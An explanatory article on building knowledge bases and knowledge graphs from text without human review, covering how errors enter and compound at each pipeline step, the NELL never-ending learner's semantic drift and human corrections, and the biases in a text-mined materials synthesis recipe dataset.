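# Building knowledge bases from text without human review: how ready AI systems are and how errors spread

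## How text becomes a knowledge base and where errors enter

A knowledge base is a collection of facts about named things (people, companies, drugs, places) that people or programs consult instead of the original texts. Some are tables and some are linked pages, as in a wiki. Many are knowledge graphs, networks in which each thing is a node and each fact is a labelled link between two nodes. Researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

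For a long time, people built the most trusted knowledge bases. Volunteers edit Wikidata, and experts maintain the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large thesaurus of biomedical terms. Programs have extracted facts from text since the early 1990s, at first with hand-written patterns. Large language models (LLMs) have made extraction much easier, because a user can describe the wanted facts in plain words and the model writes them out.

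Some systems now build and update a knowledge base without a human checking individual facts before use, a process called autonomous construction. Whether this is safe depends on how often each step goes wrong and on error propagation, where an error at one step causes errors in later steps or in whatever people do with the knowledge base.

### One passage, step by step

Suppose that a business archive contains this invented passage:

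> Maria Lindqvist founded Norvik Instruments in Bergen in 1998. Her brother Anders did not invest in the company. In 2007 Norvik Instruments bought Halden Optics, which makes microscope lenses. Lindqvist was chief executive until 2019, when Petra Moen succeeded her.

A careful reader would take ten facts from it: who founded the company, where and when; that Anders is Maria's brother and did not invest; the purchase, its year and what Halden Optics makes; and the two chief executives with their dates.

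A program first cuts the documents into chunks, because whole collections do not fit into a model's input. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) mentions a dataset of more than 13 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Microsoft's GraphRAG method, reports that longer chunks need fewer calls to the model, but that the model then overlooks more of what appears early in each chunk. GPT-4 found almost twice as many mentions of things when the text was cut into chunks of 600 tokens instead of 2,400.

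Short chunks, however, can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. If the cut falls after the first sentence about Norvik, the next chunk opens with "Her brother Anders", with no indication of whose brother he is. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, a paper on an open-source graph builder, notes that this produces nodes named "he" or "his father" that cannot connect to anything. A common remedy is to let chunks overlap. Zeng, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *LEC-KG*, a system for Chinese reports on the United Nations development goals, use chunks of 2,000 characters that share 200 with their neighbours.

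**Extraction.** A language model now reads each chunk and writes out triples. Say it returns these nine:

| Triple | Verdict |
|---|---|
| (Maria Lindqvist, founded, Norvik Instruments) | correct |
| (Norvik Instruments, founded in year, 1998) | correct |
| (Anders, brother of, Maria Lindqvist) | correct |
| (Halden Optics, makes, microscope lenses) | correct |
| (Maria Lindqvist, chief executive until 2019, Norvik Instruments) | correct |
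| (Petra Moen, chief executive from 2019, Norvik Instruments) | correct |
| (Anders, invested in, Norvik Instruments) | lost negation |
| (Halden Optics, bought, Norvik Instruments) | reversed relation |
| (Maria Lindqvist, studied at, University of Bergen) | invented fact |

The founding city and the year of the purchase are missing altogether, which makes them omissions.

Real systems produce all of these errors. A manual review of 50 errors in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) found "contains" where the right relation was "part of", and "notable work" as the link between Mozart and Salzburg, his birthplace. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which works with datasheets for electronic parts, reports frequent omissions when a model has to build the whole graph in one pass. Its own pipeline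 works in stages, partly so that the intermediate results can be used to trace an error to the stage where it entered.

Negation is awkward to store even when the model detects it. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (Kabal, Harzallah and colleagues, 2026) includes the extracted triple (37 adults, did not have, psychiatric disorders). Only the wording of the relation marks the negation, so a later clean-up that shortened "did not have" to "have" would reverse the finding. Rajah's engine therefore stores negation as a separate mark on the link. The problem is older than language models. *UnCommonSense* (2022) found quality problems in many of the 350,000 negated statements in Quasimodo, a collection of everyday knowledge extracted from text.

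One fairly large count of such errors is encouraging. Of 6,014 triples extracted by an automated research system, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) classed 2.4% as anomalous: 1.48% were related to the evidence but not stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted its direction or meaning. Such a count covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't include omissions.

**Entity resolution.** The program then decides which names refer to the same thing. Suppose another document in the archive mentions an "M. Lindqvist" at a trade fair, and a third reviews a concert by the cellist Maria Lindqvist. If the program creates a separate node for "M. Lindqvist", the founder has a duplicate, and a search for her misses the facts attached to the second node. If the program adds the cellist's facts to the founder's node, the result is a false merge, and the founder, a microscope maker, is wrongly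 listed as having recorded the Bach suites.

*Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of damage. Duplicates leave the information about each thing incomplete, while false merges add wrong links to the graph, which spread through queries and any model trained on it. Human checkers for *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) found that one merge had joined two Renaissance noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga, and another had joined two pieces of Linux software because one normally works on top of the other.

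Simple rules do not solve the problem. Edge and colleagues matched names letter by letter, which keeps "M. Lindqvist" apart from "Maria Lindqvist" and would merge the founder with the cellist. They consider their method fairly resilient to duplicates, because duplicates tend to end up in the same cluster when the program summarises the graph, but this does not protect against false merges. Builders cannot skip entity resolution either. *Less is More* (2025) shows that without it a graph has no links between chunks, and searching the graph is then no better than searching the text directly. Deciding whether two names refer to the same entity requires context, which models sometimes miss. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025) gives the example of a model that read "Tiger lost the US Open" and overlooked the clue that the tournament was golf,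 not tennis.

**Fitting facts to a schema.** A schema is the list of types and relations that the knowledge base allows. Without one, the same relation can be recorded under many names. In a trial on their reports, Zeng and colleagues got over 200 relation expressions, including "locatedIn", "situatedAt" and "withinRegionOf" for the same relation. They reduced these to 89 with a model's help and a manual check. But fitting facts to a schema can also introduce errors. If the schema has "subsidiary of" but not "bought", the program must swap subject and object, or it will record Norvik Instruments as a subsidiary of the firm it bought. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that a language model misread the relations of UMLS and relied on its own interpretation of the words, even with several examples in its instructions.

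A schema allows automatic checks. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a graph of machine-learning models that simulate atoms. The system checks each new portion of the graph against written constraints, passes any violations to a language model for repair, and repeats until none remain. In one case, a model's training record lacked its dataset, and the repair step added it from the original sources. Such checks catch gaps and malformed entries, but they would accept (Halden Optics, bought, Norvik Instruments) even if it were false, because one company can buy another.

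**Storing.** A careful system stores each fact with its provenance, the record of which passage and which processing step produced it. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) worked at Google with 1.6 billion triples from over a billion web pages and kept the page, the extracting program and the context for every triple. Rajah warns that if a program writes a dummy link when extraction yields nothing, nobody can later tell that link from a real one, so his engine stops with an error message instead.

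**Updating.** If a 2025 newspaper in the archive reports that Tomas Berg has replaced Petra Moen as chief executive, a program that only adds facts will list both as chief executive, with nothing to mark Moen's entry as outdated. Rajah gives an example from fiction, in which such a graph lists two characters as allies and enemies at the same time. His engine records the period for which a relation held, if the text gives one, and can mark an earlier relation as ended when a later document reports an incompatible one. In his own test on long chat histories, giving these periods to the answering model raised its score on questions about time from 0.496 to 0.881. Outdated facts do further harm in a feedback loop, where stored output becomes input to later extractions.

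### Unfaithful facts and faithful copies of errors

The program made every mistake described so far, but the passage could also be wrong. If the passage says Lindqvist founded the company in 1998 and he actually founded it in 1996, a triple with 1998 is faithful, meaning that its source text supports it, but false.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) illustrates how extraction can succeed or fail with a constructed example about Barack Obama's nationality. Four web pages list the USA, two wrongly list Kenya and two list no nationality. Five extraction programs of varying quality read all eight. A program can correctly copy a true statement or a false one. It can also misread a page and produce a false statement, or misread a page that lists Kenya and produce "USA", which is true by accident. Counting votes does not help, because the programs return each country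 twelve times. The tie can be broken only by estimating the reliability of the pages and the reliability of the programs separately.

Errors in the source text and errors made during extraction need different remedies, because fixing one kind does not fix the other. In their web-scale study, Dong and colleagues looked for the cause of 25 randomly chosen false triples. The program had picked out the wrong words as a fact in 11 of them, chosen the wrong entity in 11 (the musical *Les Misérables* became the novel), and chosen the wrong relation in 5; some triples had more than one fault. Only one came from an error on the web page. The sample is tiny and the programs predate language models. As extraction improves, source errors should make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

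Errors in the source text can be very small. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 17 research papers on children's mental well-being into graphs. When they queried one of the graphs, a figure appeared as 1.77 in one place and 1.78 in another. They could trace the inconsistency to a typo in the original paper because the graph recorded where its information came from.

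A triple that happens to be true but isn't in the text also needs a rule. A model that reads the Norvik passage might add (Bergen, located in, Norway), which is correct but not stated in the passage. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) counts any triple the text doesn't state as hallucinated, even if it is true. Nobody can check a fact against its source if no passage supports it, which is a reason to accept a rule that seems strict.

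### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers describe how well an extraction went. Precision is the share of stored facts that are correct. Of the nine triples in the table six are correct, so precision is 6/9, or 67%. Recall is the share of the facts in the source that were stored: six out of ten, or 60%. The lost negation and the reversed purchase count against both, because each adds a wrong triple and leaves a real fact missing. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

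F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.60 / 1.267 = 0.63

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by storing three safe facts and skipping the rest.

Two knowledge graphs with similar F1 scores can be very different. *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts*, by Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues, compared LLM-based graph builders on three computer science abstracts, using models from 2025 and earlier. On one abstract, two systems tied at an F1 of 0.53, but one had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.39, while the other had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.74. Precision matters more to someone who plans to act on each entry unchecked, and recall matters more to someone compiling a list of drug interactions to warn about. On another abstract, all the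 systems agreed on just one of the 15 expected triples. Three abstracts are too few to rank the systems.

All three measures also depend on a gold standard, the list of facts that human annotators regard as right, and annotators make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues cite a test sentence about a Pakistani footballer who plays for the national team. The gold standard lists Pakistan as his place of birth, which the sentence does not state. GPT-4 gave his citizenship and his team, which the sentence does state, and its answer scored an F1 of about 61% under strict matching.

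### What small error rates add up to

Suppose that splitting, extraction, entity resolution and schema fitting each get 98% of facts right. If an error at any step permanently spoils a fact, and errors at different steps are independent, about 92% of facts come through intact (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.922). Without independence, the share of wrong facts could range from 2%, if all four steps always failed on the same difficult facts, to 8%, if no two steps ever failed on the same fact. The 98% figure is a weaker assumption than independence, because a developer who tests entity resolution on clean names will measure higher accuracy than the same program achieves on references like "his father".

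The second calculation estimates how often an answer has full support. To find out who runs the owner of Halden Optics, a program needs three facts, namely the purchase, the 2019 succession and the 2025 succession. If each fact is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, all three are correct about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857). With ten facts, the figure drops to 60%. Independence is doubtful here, since facts from one badly scanned document tend to be wrong together. For three facts, this could raise the figure to as much as 95%, while the least favourable pattern of errors would lower it only to 85%.

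False merges differ from other errors because one wrong decision can create many errors at once. Suppose a system mistakenly merges a person with 40 stored facts and another with 10, all correct and distinct. A search for either person now returns 50 facts, of which 10 (20%) are wrong for the first person and 40 (80%) are wrong for the second. This calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, since they all come from the same merge. Each triple still matches its source sentence, so precision measured against those sentences would be 100%. This is probably the best reason not to judge a knowledge base by the accuracy of its triples alone.

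Kabal and colleagues measured the practical effect of such faults by training models to sort 1,032 biomedical terms into eight classes with the help of a graph. The best accuracy was 71% with a graph derived from UMLS, and 57% and 59% with two graphs extracted automatically from medical abstracts. Wrong facts explain only part of the gap, because the extracted graphs were also much smaller and were split into thousands of disconnected fragments.

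### Who checks the facts

The amount of human review varies. A person may check every fact against its source before anyone uses it, or check only some of the facts, either a random sample or the ones that look doubtful. In autonomous construction, nobody checks the facts.

Checking a random sample of facts gives an estimate of the error rate but repairs only the errors in that sample. Checking the doubtful facts instead repairs more errors per hour, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of the rate and misses any error that looked certain. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which deals with sentences translated into logical formulas, uses LLM judges (language models that mark items in place of a human) to pick out the items most likely to be wrong and sends those to people. Even full review can miss errors, since a reviewer who compares each triple only with the sentence it came from would approve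 all 50 facts in the merged record.

The first argument for autonomy is volume. At ten seconds per triple, one person would need about 500 years without a break to check the 1.6 billion triples of the Google study. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* calls manual inspection the most reliable method but notes that the money and time it takes grow in proportion to the size of the collection. Waiting for review also means that a graph falls behind its sources. The builders of the graph of atomic simulation models say that checking every aspect by hand would defeat the purpose of automating the work. Reviewers also tire, so *VArify* (2026), a tool for checking AI answers in food science, shows an overview first and details only where something looks wrong. Its designers leave open whether this reduces the effort or only shifts it elsewhere. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025)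 sees models' progress in matching and merging entities as a path towards full autonomy.

Chen and colleagues show most clearly why others hold back. They tested seven models, and the current version of their study includes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from 2026. Each model received three sentences at a time, with the previous three as context and no schema. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 0 to 5, and on a trial set its scores were identical to those of human experts 81% of the time. Current models do well on faithfulness to the text. In the first round of extraction, accuracy ranged from 3.98 for Llama 4 Maverick to 4.83 for GPT-5.4, and every model scored at least 4.9 for leaving out material that the text did not support.

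The graphs differed greatly in size and connectedness. From the same text, GPT-4o produced 6,890 nodes in the first round and GPT-5.4 produced 10,307. In the finished graphs, the largest connected part held 73% of the nodes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for GPT-5.4, the model with the most accurate triples. A user who follows links from one finding to the next would get very different results depending on which model built the graph.

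Chen and colleagues conclude that experts must still verify such graphs when the stakes are high, as in clinical, educational or policy decisions. They worry mostly about findings that come with conditions. One of the papers links each extra daily hour of television at 12 months of age with an IQ score 2.72 points lower at four and a half. After adjustment for the mother's education and mental health, among other factors, the difference is 1.55 points. A triple that gave the first number without mentioning the adjustment would match its source sentence, but a health official who relied on it would overstate the adjusted association by three quarters.

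## NELL, a system that learned from its own extractions

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) in January 2010 and kept it running for years. The program read web pages around the clock, stored facts from them, and used those facts to train itself for the next round of reading. NELL is therefore a long test of a feedback loop with little human review. Its methods predate large language models, but its builders measured its accuracy several times and recorded when people corrected it.

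### The learning cycle

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of NELL. The designers supplied 500 million web pages and a schema of 123 categories (city, bird, scientist and so on) and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 correct examples, or seeds, for each. One component learned phrases that often occur around known members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. It then searched the pages for those phrases and treated whatever appeared in place of X as a candidate for the category. A second component found candidates in lists and tables, a third judged a phrase by its spelling and its words, and a fourth derived rules from stored relations, for example that an NBA player plays basketball.

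In each iteration, which took about a day, NELL promoted the strongest candidates to what its designers call beliefs, and its components retrained on the enlarged set. A candidate needed either a probability above 90% from one component or support from several. For text patterns, the probability was 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of learned patterns that had found the candidate. One pattern gives 50%, three give 87.5%, and four give 94%, so a candidate found by four patterns needed no other support. The linguist Dennis Baron, writing on the blog of Oxford University Press (2010), found that NELL had given a score of 87.5% to the claim that metaphors are "tools". The formula ignores the quality of the patterns, so four bad ones are also enough for promotion. This version of NELL also never withdrew a belief.

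### Semantic drift and the cookies error

*Never Ending Learning*, an October 2010 talk by Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, illustrates how such a cycle can go wrong. A program starts with the seed cities Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino and learns the patterns "mayor of X" and "live in X". It uses these patterns to find San Francisco and Austin, but also "denial", because people live in denial. From "denial" it learns the pattern "traits such as X", which leads it to add anxiety and selfishness as cities. Researchers call this semantic drift, which Murphy and Curran describe in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* as extracted terms quickly moving away from the meaning of the seeds.

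NELL's best-known error began with a true belief, that "cookies" are baked goods. But many web pages use the word for the small files that websites leave in a browser, in phrases such as "cookies are enabled in". The text component therefore learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods and used it to find "persistent cookies", which are files that remain after the browser closes. The spelling component gave a high score to any phrase ending in "cookies". Because two components supported the candidate, NELL promoted it to a belief.

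That account comes from Carlson and colleagues. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a feature on the project, names "internet cookies" as the entry that set off a "domino effect" in the baked goods category, and Baron lists both phrases. Press reports at the time said that NELL then filed computer files under baked goods too, because the sentences "I deleted my Internet cookies" and "I deleted my files" have the same form.

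The fault resembles a false merge, since one word stood for two different things. At this stage, NELL stored phrases with no separate record of the things they referred to. The agreement between components was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because both relied on the word "cookies" and had learned from the same stored beliefs. If two components each err 20% of the time, both will be wrong about the same item only 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 20% of the time when they aren't.

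A small model helps to see when a loop like this gets out of hand. Suppose that ordinary misreading adds 50 wrong beliefs in every iteration, and that each wrong belief from one iteration brings in r more in the next. The number of new wrong beliefs is then

w(next) = 50 + r × w(now)

With r = 0.5 the number levels off at 100 per iteration, and with r = 0.9 at 500. If r is 1 or more, the number never levels off. Deleting every wrong belief lowers the number but doesn't change r, so with r = 0.9 the number passes 250 again within seven iterations. Lowering r requires changing how the program learns, such as by removing a bad pattern or adding a constraint. In a real system, r would differ between categories.

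### Coupled training

NELL's main defence was to learn many categories and relations together, an approach from *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2009). A program that learns only cities cannot detect that "denial" is not a city. If it also learns emotions, and the schema allows nothing to be both, a stored belief that denial is an emotion will prevent the program from classifying it as a city.

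Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Never-Ending Learning*, a retrospective on the project, list five kinds of constraint:

- Components that look at the same phrase in different ways should agree on its category.
- Members of a narrower category must belong to the wider one, so every beverage is a food.
- Some categories exclude each other, as beverages and cities do.
- Each relation accepts only certain types, so "zoo in city" needs a zoo and a city.
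- New beliefs should fit the rules that NELL has learned from its stored relations.

Mitchell and colleagues reported in their talk that coupling raised precision in an early test on 44 categories and 27 relations. After ten iterations, precision on categories was 0.41 for the text component alone, 0.59 for the component for lists and tables, and 0.90 with coupling. For relations, the figures were 0.69, 0.91 and 0.95.

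Coupling can catch an error only if it contradicts something. "Persistent cookies" probably got through because NELL hadn't put it in a competing category. NELL also listed computer scientists from other fields as machine-learning authors, and Mitchell and colleagues expected that adding a category for authors in a neighbouring field would help. Like other schema checks, coupling also misses false relations between things of the right types. For example, NELL recorded that Southwest Airlines has offices in San Diego, but the airline has no corporate office there.

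In the 2010 version of NELL, the constraints barred a phrase from a category if it already belonged to an incompatible one, and NELL never deleted beliefs. If it first put a phrase in the wrong category, that error would therefore block the correct one. Later versions could delete beliefs and treated the constraints as penalties that strong evidence could outweigh.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a program of this kind can detect whether its beliefs are consistent but not whether they are correct. They report a partial solution. If three or more components are better than chance and make independent errors, the accuracy of each can be calculated from how often they agree. A version with a weaker assumption about independence came within 0.01 of the true accuracy, on average, for 15 of NELL's categories. At the time of the retrospective, NELL did not yet use this method to monitor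 itself.

### Precision over time

After 67 days and 66 iterations, NELL held 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods and drew 100 beliefs at random from each for several people to judge. The last column below shows the error rate in each sample multiplied by the number of beliefs.

| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Precision in sample | Implied wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
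| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

The average, weighted by the size of each period, is 74%. With samples of 100, each estimate could be off by six to ten percentage points, which is too little to explain a fall from 90% to 57%. The judges also accepted facts that were no longer true, such as a former coach listed as a coach, because NELL could not store dates.

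Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones were harder to get right, and it was retrained on its own mistakes, which led it to make more. They did not run a version without retraining for comparison, so they could not say how much each contributed.

Their figures for 14 individual categories and relations suggest that growing difficulty does not fully explain the decline, which was very uneven. Nine of the 14 still had a precision above 90% in the last period, on samples of 25 beliefs. Precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while the number of new entries rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Casino spam had filled the category with strings like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". A category full of errors can thus grow faster than an accurate one, which lowers the average precision of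 the whole knowledge base.

### Human correction

During those 67 days, people only approved or rejected the rules that NELL had derived, which took a few minutes every ten iterations. Even this brief review could affect many beliefs, since one rule can produce many. One rejected rule in Mitchell and colleagues' talk, under which every university plays basketball, matched 3,063 unlabeled cases.

The team began correcting the beliefs themselves at iteration 100. Every ten iterations, they allowed five minutes for each category and relation. With the 182 categories and relations NELL had at the start, a full round would take about 15 hours, much more than the few minutes every two weeks that Carnegie Mellon University mentions. Three quarters of the categories and relations needed little or no correction. The other 45 needed a lot, and the quick remedy was to delete everything extracted after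 a chosen iteration and label some counterexamples.

The emotions category shows why five minutes could be enough, since a look at its latest entries would have revealed the problem. Its earliest entries included shame, guilt and regret. By iteration 100 it had 2,636 entries, and the newest included "policy relevance" and "practical assistance". One of its newest patterns was "browser with JavaScript X".

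The talk gives four estimates of precision for 2010: 0.90, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.87. The last is from October, when NELL held about 440,000 beliefs and the reviews had begun. Some of the rise from 0.71 to 0.87 must come from the deletions alone, because removing a block of mostly wrong beliefs raises precision even if extraction has not improved.

Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) tested how accurately NELL read in an earlier version of *Never-Ending Learning*. They took the knowledge base from ten points in its history, retrained NELL on each version, and had it read the same web text each time. They then checked the ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations. Precision was fairly high at iteration 166, lower from iteration 261 to 731, and highest in the most recent iterations, reaching 0.85 at iteration 886 in November 2014.

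Mitchell and colleagues attribute the early peak to an unusual amount of human feedback and call the gain temporary. Iterations 100 to 166 received about 26,000 of the 85,088 corrections made up to 2014, or 31%. The October 2010 estimate of 0.87 falls within this burst, so it does not show what lighter review would have achieved. The later dip fits the small model's prediction above for when people delete errors without removing their causes, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test that explanation.

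The recovery after the dip is evidence for the loop, because later versions of the knowledge base trained NELL to read better than earlier ones had, even though corrections became less frequent. By July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, of which 3.81 million (3%) had high confidence. But the later tests used NELL's most confident predictions, while the 2010 test used a random sample of everything it had promoted. Precision could be 0.85 on the most confident predictions and much lower overall, and neither version of *Never-Ending Learning* repeats the random sample.

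Small amounts of regular review therefore seem to have worked well against drift, provided that reviewers could undo a whole stretch of extractions. They would work much less well against scattered errors. If a reviewer checks 20 random entries from a category with 57% precision, at least one will almost certainly be wrong. At 98% precision, the chance that all 20 are correct is about two in three (0.98^20 = 0.67), so the reviewer would usually find nothing to correct. Reviewing patterns and rules may be a better use of time than reviewing facts. Carlson and colleagues point out that a person can judge a pattern like "X are enabled in" within seconds, and removing a bad pattern prevents errors in later iterations.

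### What does not carry over to language models

The weights of a language model that extracts facts change only when a developer trains it further, so storing one wrong triple about cookies does not make it misread the next page. In the small model, r is zero if nothing stored goes back into the process. NELL's decline from 90% to 57% therefore does not predict how a program will perform if it reads each document once with a fixed model. Entity resolution is a partial exception, because programs often compare new names with stored nodes. A node that already mixes two people will match facts about either of them, so it can accumulate more errors.

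Language models also read differently from NELL, which depended on the web repeating the same fact in many places. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues still listed the close analysis of single passages as future work. A current model would be very unlikely to mistake a sentence about browser settings for one about baking. It more often makes errors such as dropping a condition or reversing a relation. These errors may not cluster in one category where a quick look would reveal them, so reviewers may not find them as easily as they found NELL's.

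Asking the same model twice, or asking it to judge its own output, can still produce agreement without independent evidence, much as NELL's two components agreed about persistent cookies. NELL's feedback loop also recurs when a model reads its own notes before writing new ones, or when a developer trains a model on the contents of the knowledge base.

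## Synthesis recipes mined from materials science papers

Computers can propose new inorganic materials, such as battery cathodes and superconductors, much faster than chemists can work out how to make them. Between 2016 and 2019, Gerbrand Ceder's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory extracted recipes for known materials from published papers, hoping that models could learn from them how to make new ones. Wenhao Sun, who took part, later reviewed the results with Nicholas David in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (2024). They concluded that models trained on the recipes mostly learned what chemists usually do.

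The project predates large language models. Unlike NELL, it did not retrain its programs on what they had stored, so it had no feedback loop. Its most serious errors were omissions.

### Five steps and their losses

In solid-state synthesis, a chemist mixes powders (the precursors), grinds them and heats them in a furnace until they react to form the target material. The Berkeley pipeline turned descriptions of this work into recipes in five steps:

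1. **Obtaining papers.** The group downloaded papers with the publishers' permission, but only those from after 2000, because older ones exist mainly as scans.
2. **Finding synthesis paragraphs.** A classifier picked them out by their typical vocabulary.
3. **Identifying targets and precursors.** The same compound can be an ingredient in one paper and the grinding medium in another. The program therefore replaced every chemical name with a placeholder and judged its role from the rest of the sentence.
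4. **Listing operations.** The program recognised that "calcined", "fired" and "baked" all mean heating, and looked for the time and temperature.
5. **Compiling the recipe.** It combined the results and tried to balance the chemical equation.

Kononova, Huo and colleagues (2019), in *Text-mined dataset of inorganic materials synthesis recipes*, give the numbers for the first version:

| Material left after each stage | Number |
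|---|---|
| Papers downloaded | 4,204,170 |
| Paragraphs in their experimental sections | 6,218,136 |
| Paragraphs on inorganic synthesis | 188,198 |
| Paragraphs on solid-state synthesis | 53,538 |
| Paragraphs that gave a balanced reaction | 15,144 |

Only 28% of the solid-state paragraphs produced a balanced reaction. To find out why, the group read 100 of them. Thirty did not name all the starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction. Another 42 contained the information, but the program missed a material, added an extra one or failed to parse a formula. The program recovered reactions from 28 of the 70 usable paragraphs, a recall of 40%. Sun and David's retrospective mentions the 30 incomplete paragraphs but not the 42 program failures, which makes incomplete reporting in the literature look like a larger part of the problem than it was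 at this stage.

The group accepted this loss because they preferred a missing recipe to a wrong one. When they compared 100 stored entries with the original text, 97% of the targets and 95% of the balanced reactions were correct. Synthesis conditions were less reliable, with a precision of 85% for heating temperatures and an F1 of about 65% for mixing. The chemistry was right in 93% of entries, but every detail was right in only 51%.

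A later version has 31,782 solid-state recipes. *Dataset of solution-based inorganic materials synthesis procedures extracted from the scientific literature* (Wang, Kononova and colleagues, 2022) added 35,675 recipes for reactions in liquids.

### How discarding failures skews coverage

Balancing the equation is a good automatic check. If the program overlooks a precursor or misreads a formula, the atoms on the two sides usually don't match, and the program leaves the recipe out. But some kinds of recipe fail this check much more often. Kononova and colleagues found it hard to parse glasses, mixtures and compounds with small amounts of added elements, which include many of the materials studied since 2000. Most recipes with complex organic precursors also dropped out, because their equations are difficult to balance.

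Suppose chemists publish 100 recipes for simple compounds and 100 for modified ones, and the program recovers 60 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Simple compounds then account for 75% of the 80 recipes in the dataset. Even if every recipe matches its source, anyone who counted them would conclude that chemists make simple compounds three times as often as modified ones. Detecting this error requires an independent list of the recipes that should be in the dataset, because checking stored facts against their sources cannot reveal it.

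Sun and David had such lists, because other databases record which compounds are known. They counted the combinations of two metals with oxygen, sulfur or nitrogen for which chemists have reported a compound, and checked how many had at least one recipe:

| Type of compound | Known systems | Systems with a recipe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxides | 785 | 454 | 58% |
| Sulfides | 532 | 72 | 13% |
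| Nitrides | 296 | 19 | 6% |

The gaps have more than one cause. Chemists probably did much of their work on nitrides before 2000, so the first step excluded it. Sun and David could not explain the shortage of sulfides, which matter for batteries and solar cells. They also found no metathesis reactions, in which two compounds exchange components, although one of the more reliable routes to the highly conductive oxide PtCoO₂ uses such a reaction.

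Newer systems sometimes repair incomplete records instead of discarding them. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* does this for a graph of atomic simulation models. Repair should reduce the skew caused by discarding records, but a system that has to fill every gap may fill some with guesses.

### The habits of chemists

Sun and David blame the dataset's lack of variety mostly on chemists, who find it safer to modify a known material than to look for a new one and usually stop improving a recipe once it works. The 42 most common chemical systems account for 20% of the solid-state recipes, while just two systems account for 20% of the solution-based recipes.

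Their main example is YBCO, a well-known superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. The dataset has 237 recipes for this group of elements, and 80% of them use barium carbonate as the barium source. The reaction is slow and often incomplete, so chemists have to regrind and reheat the powder. In 2001, a one-page article in a journal for chemistry teachers reported that barium peroxide shortens a student experiment from 12 hours to 4, but the dataset doesn't include this recipe. Sun and his collaborators later made YBCO with barium peroxide in 25 minutes. The peroxide is harder to weigh accurately because it slowly turns into carbonate in air, but this seems a minor drawback given the time saved.

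Papers also leave out conditions that affect the result. Chemists told Sun and David that some compounds are easier to make in winter than in summer, and that a metal or plastic container can change which crystal form appears. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate why a perfectly extracted recipe may still fail in another laboratory.

### Models that learned custom

Researchers trained several models on the recipes. One predicted the heating temperature to within 100 °C of the published value in half of its predictions. Another included the published precursors among its first five suggestions 82% of the time. Both scores measure agreement with what chemists had already done, and Sun and David doubt that matching past practice helps anyone make a new material.

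The temperature model relied mainly on the melting points of the precursors. Chemists use a rule of thumb that the heating temperature should exceed a third to a half of the melting point, so the model may just have learned the rule they followed. Predicted reaction times also reflect chemists' habits, because many leave a furnace on overnight for convenience. A model trained on the YBCO recipes would be unlikely to suggest barium peroxide.

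Better evidence comes from a study by Jia and colleagues that Sun and David cite. For one family of metal oxides, an ingredient's popularity did not correlate with success. Models trained on randomly chosen reactions also did better than models trained on a larger set of reactions chosen by people, which suggests that the human selection itself did harm.

Customary precursors are not always a bad choice, however. In *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026) calculated which precursors should most favour the target over unwanted products for 2,495 of the text-mined reactions. Chemists had used the best available set in 41% of cases, and 63% of the reactions came close to the optimum. But the sample covers only oxides of two metals, the best-documented part of the dataset, so it excludes YBCO, which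 has three. The measure also doesn't account for how long a reaction takes.

The same study shows how missing recipes can affect later work. Schlesinger and colleagues treat materials above a certain value on their measure as unlikely to be makeable, because 92% of the recipes fell below it. If the Berkeley pipeline lost recipes for difficult materials more often than for easy ones, this limit would be too strict, and chemists who relied on it might reject materials they could make. Schlesinger and colleagues do warn against using it as a strict cutoff.

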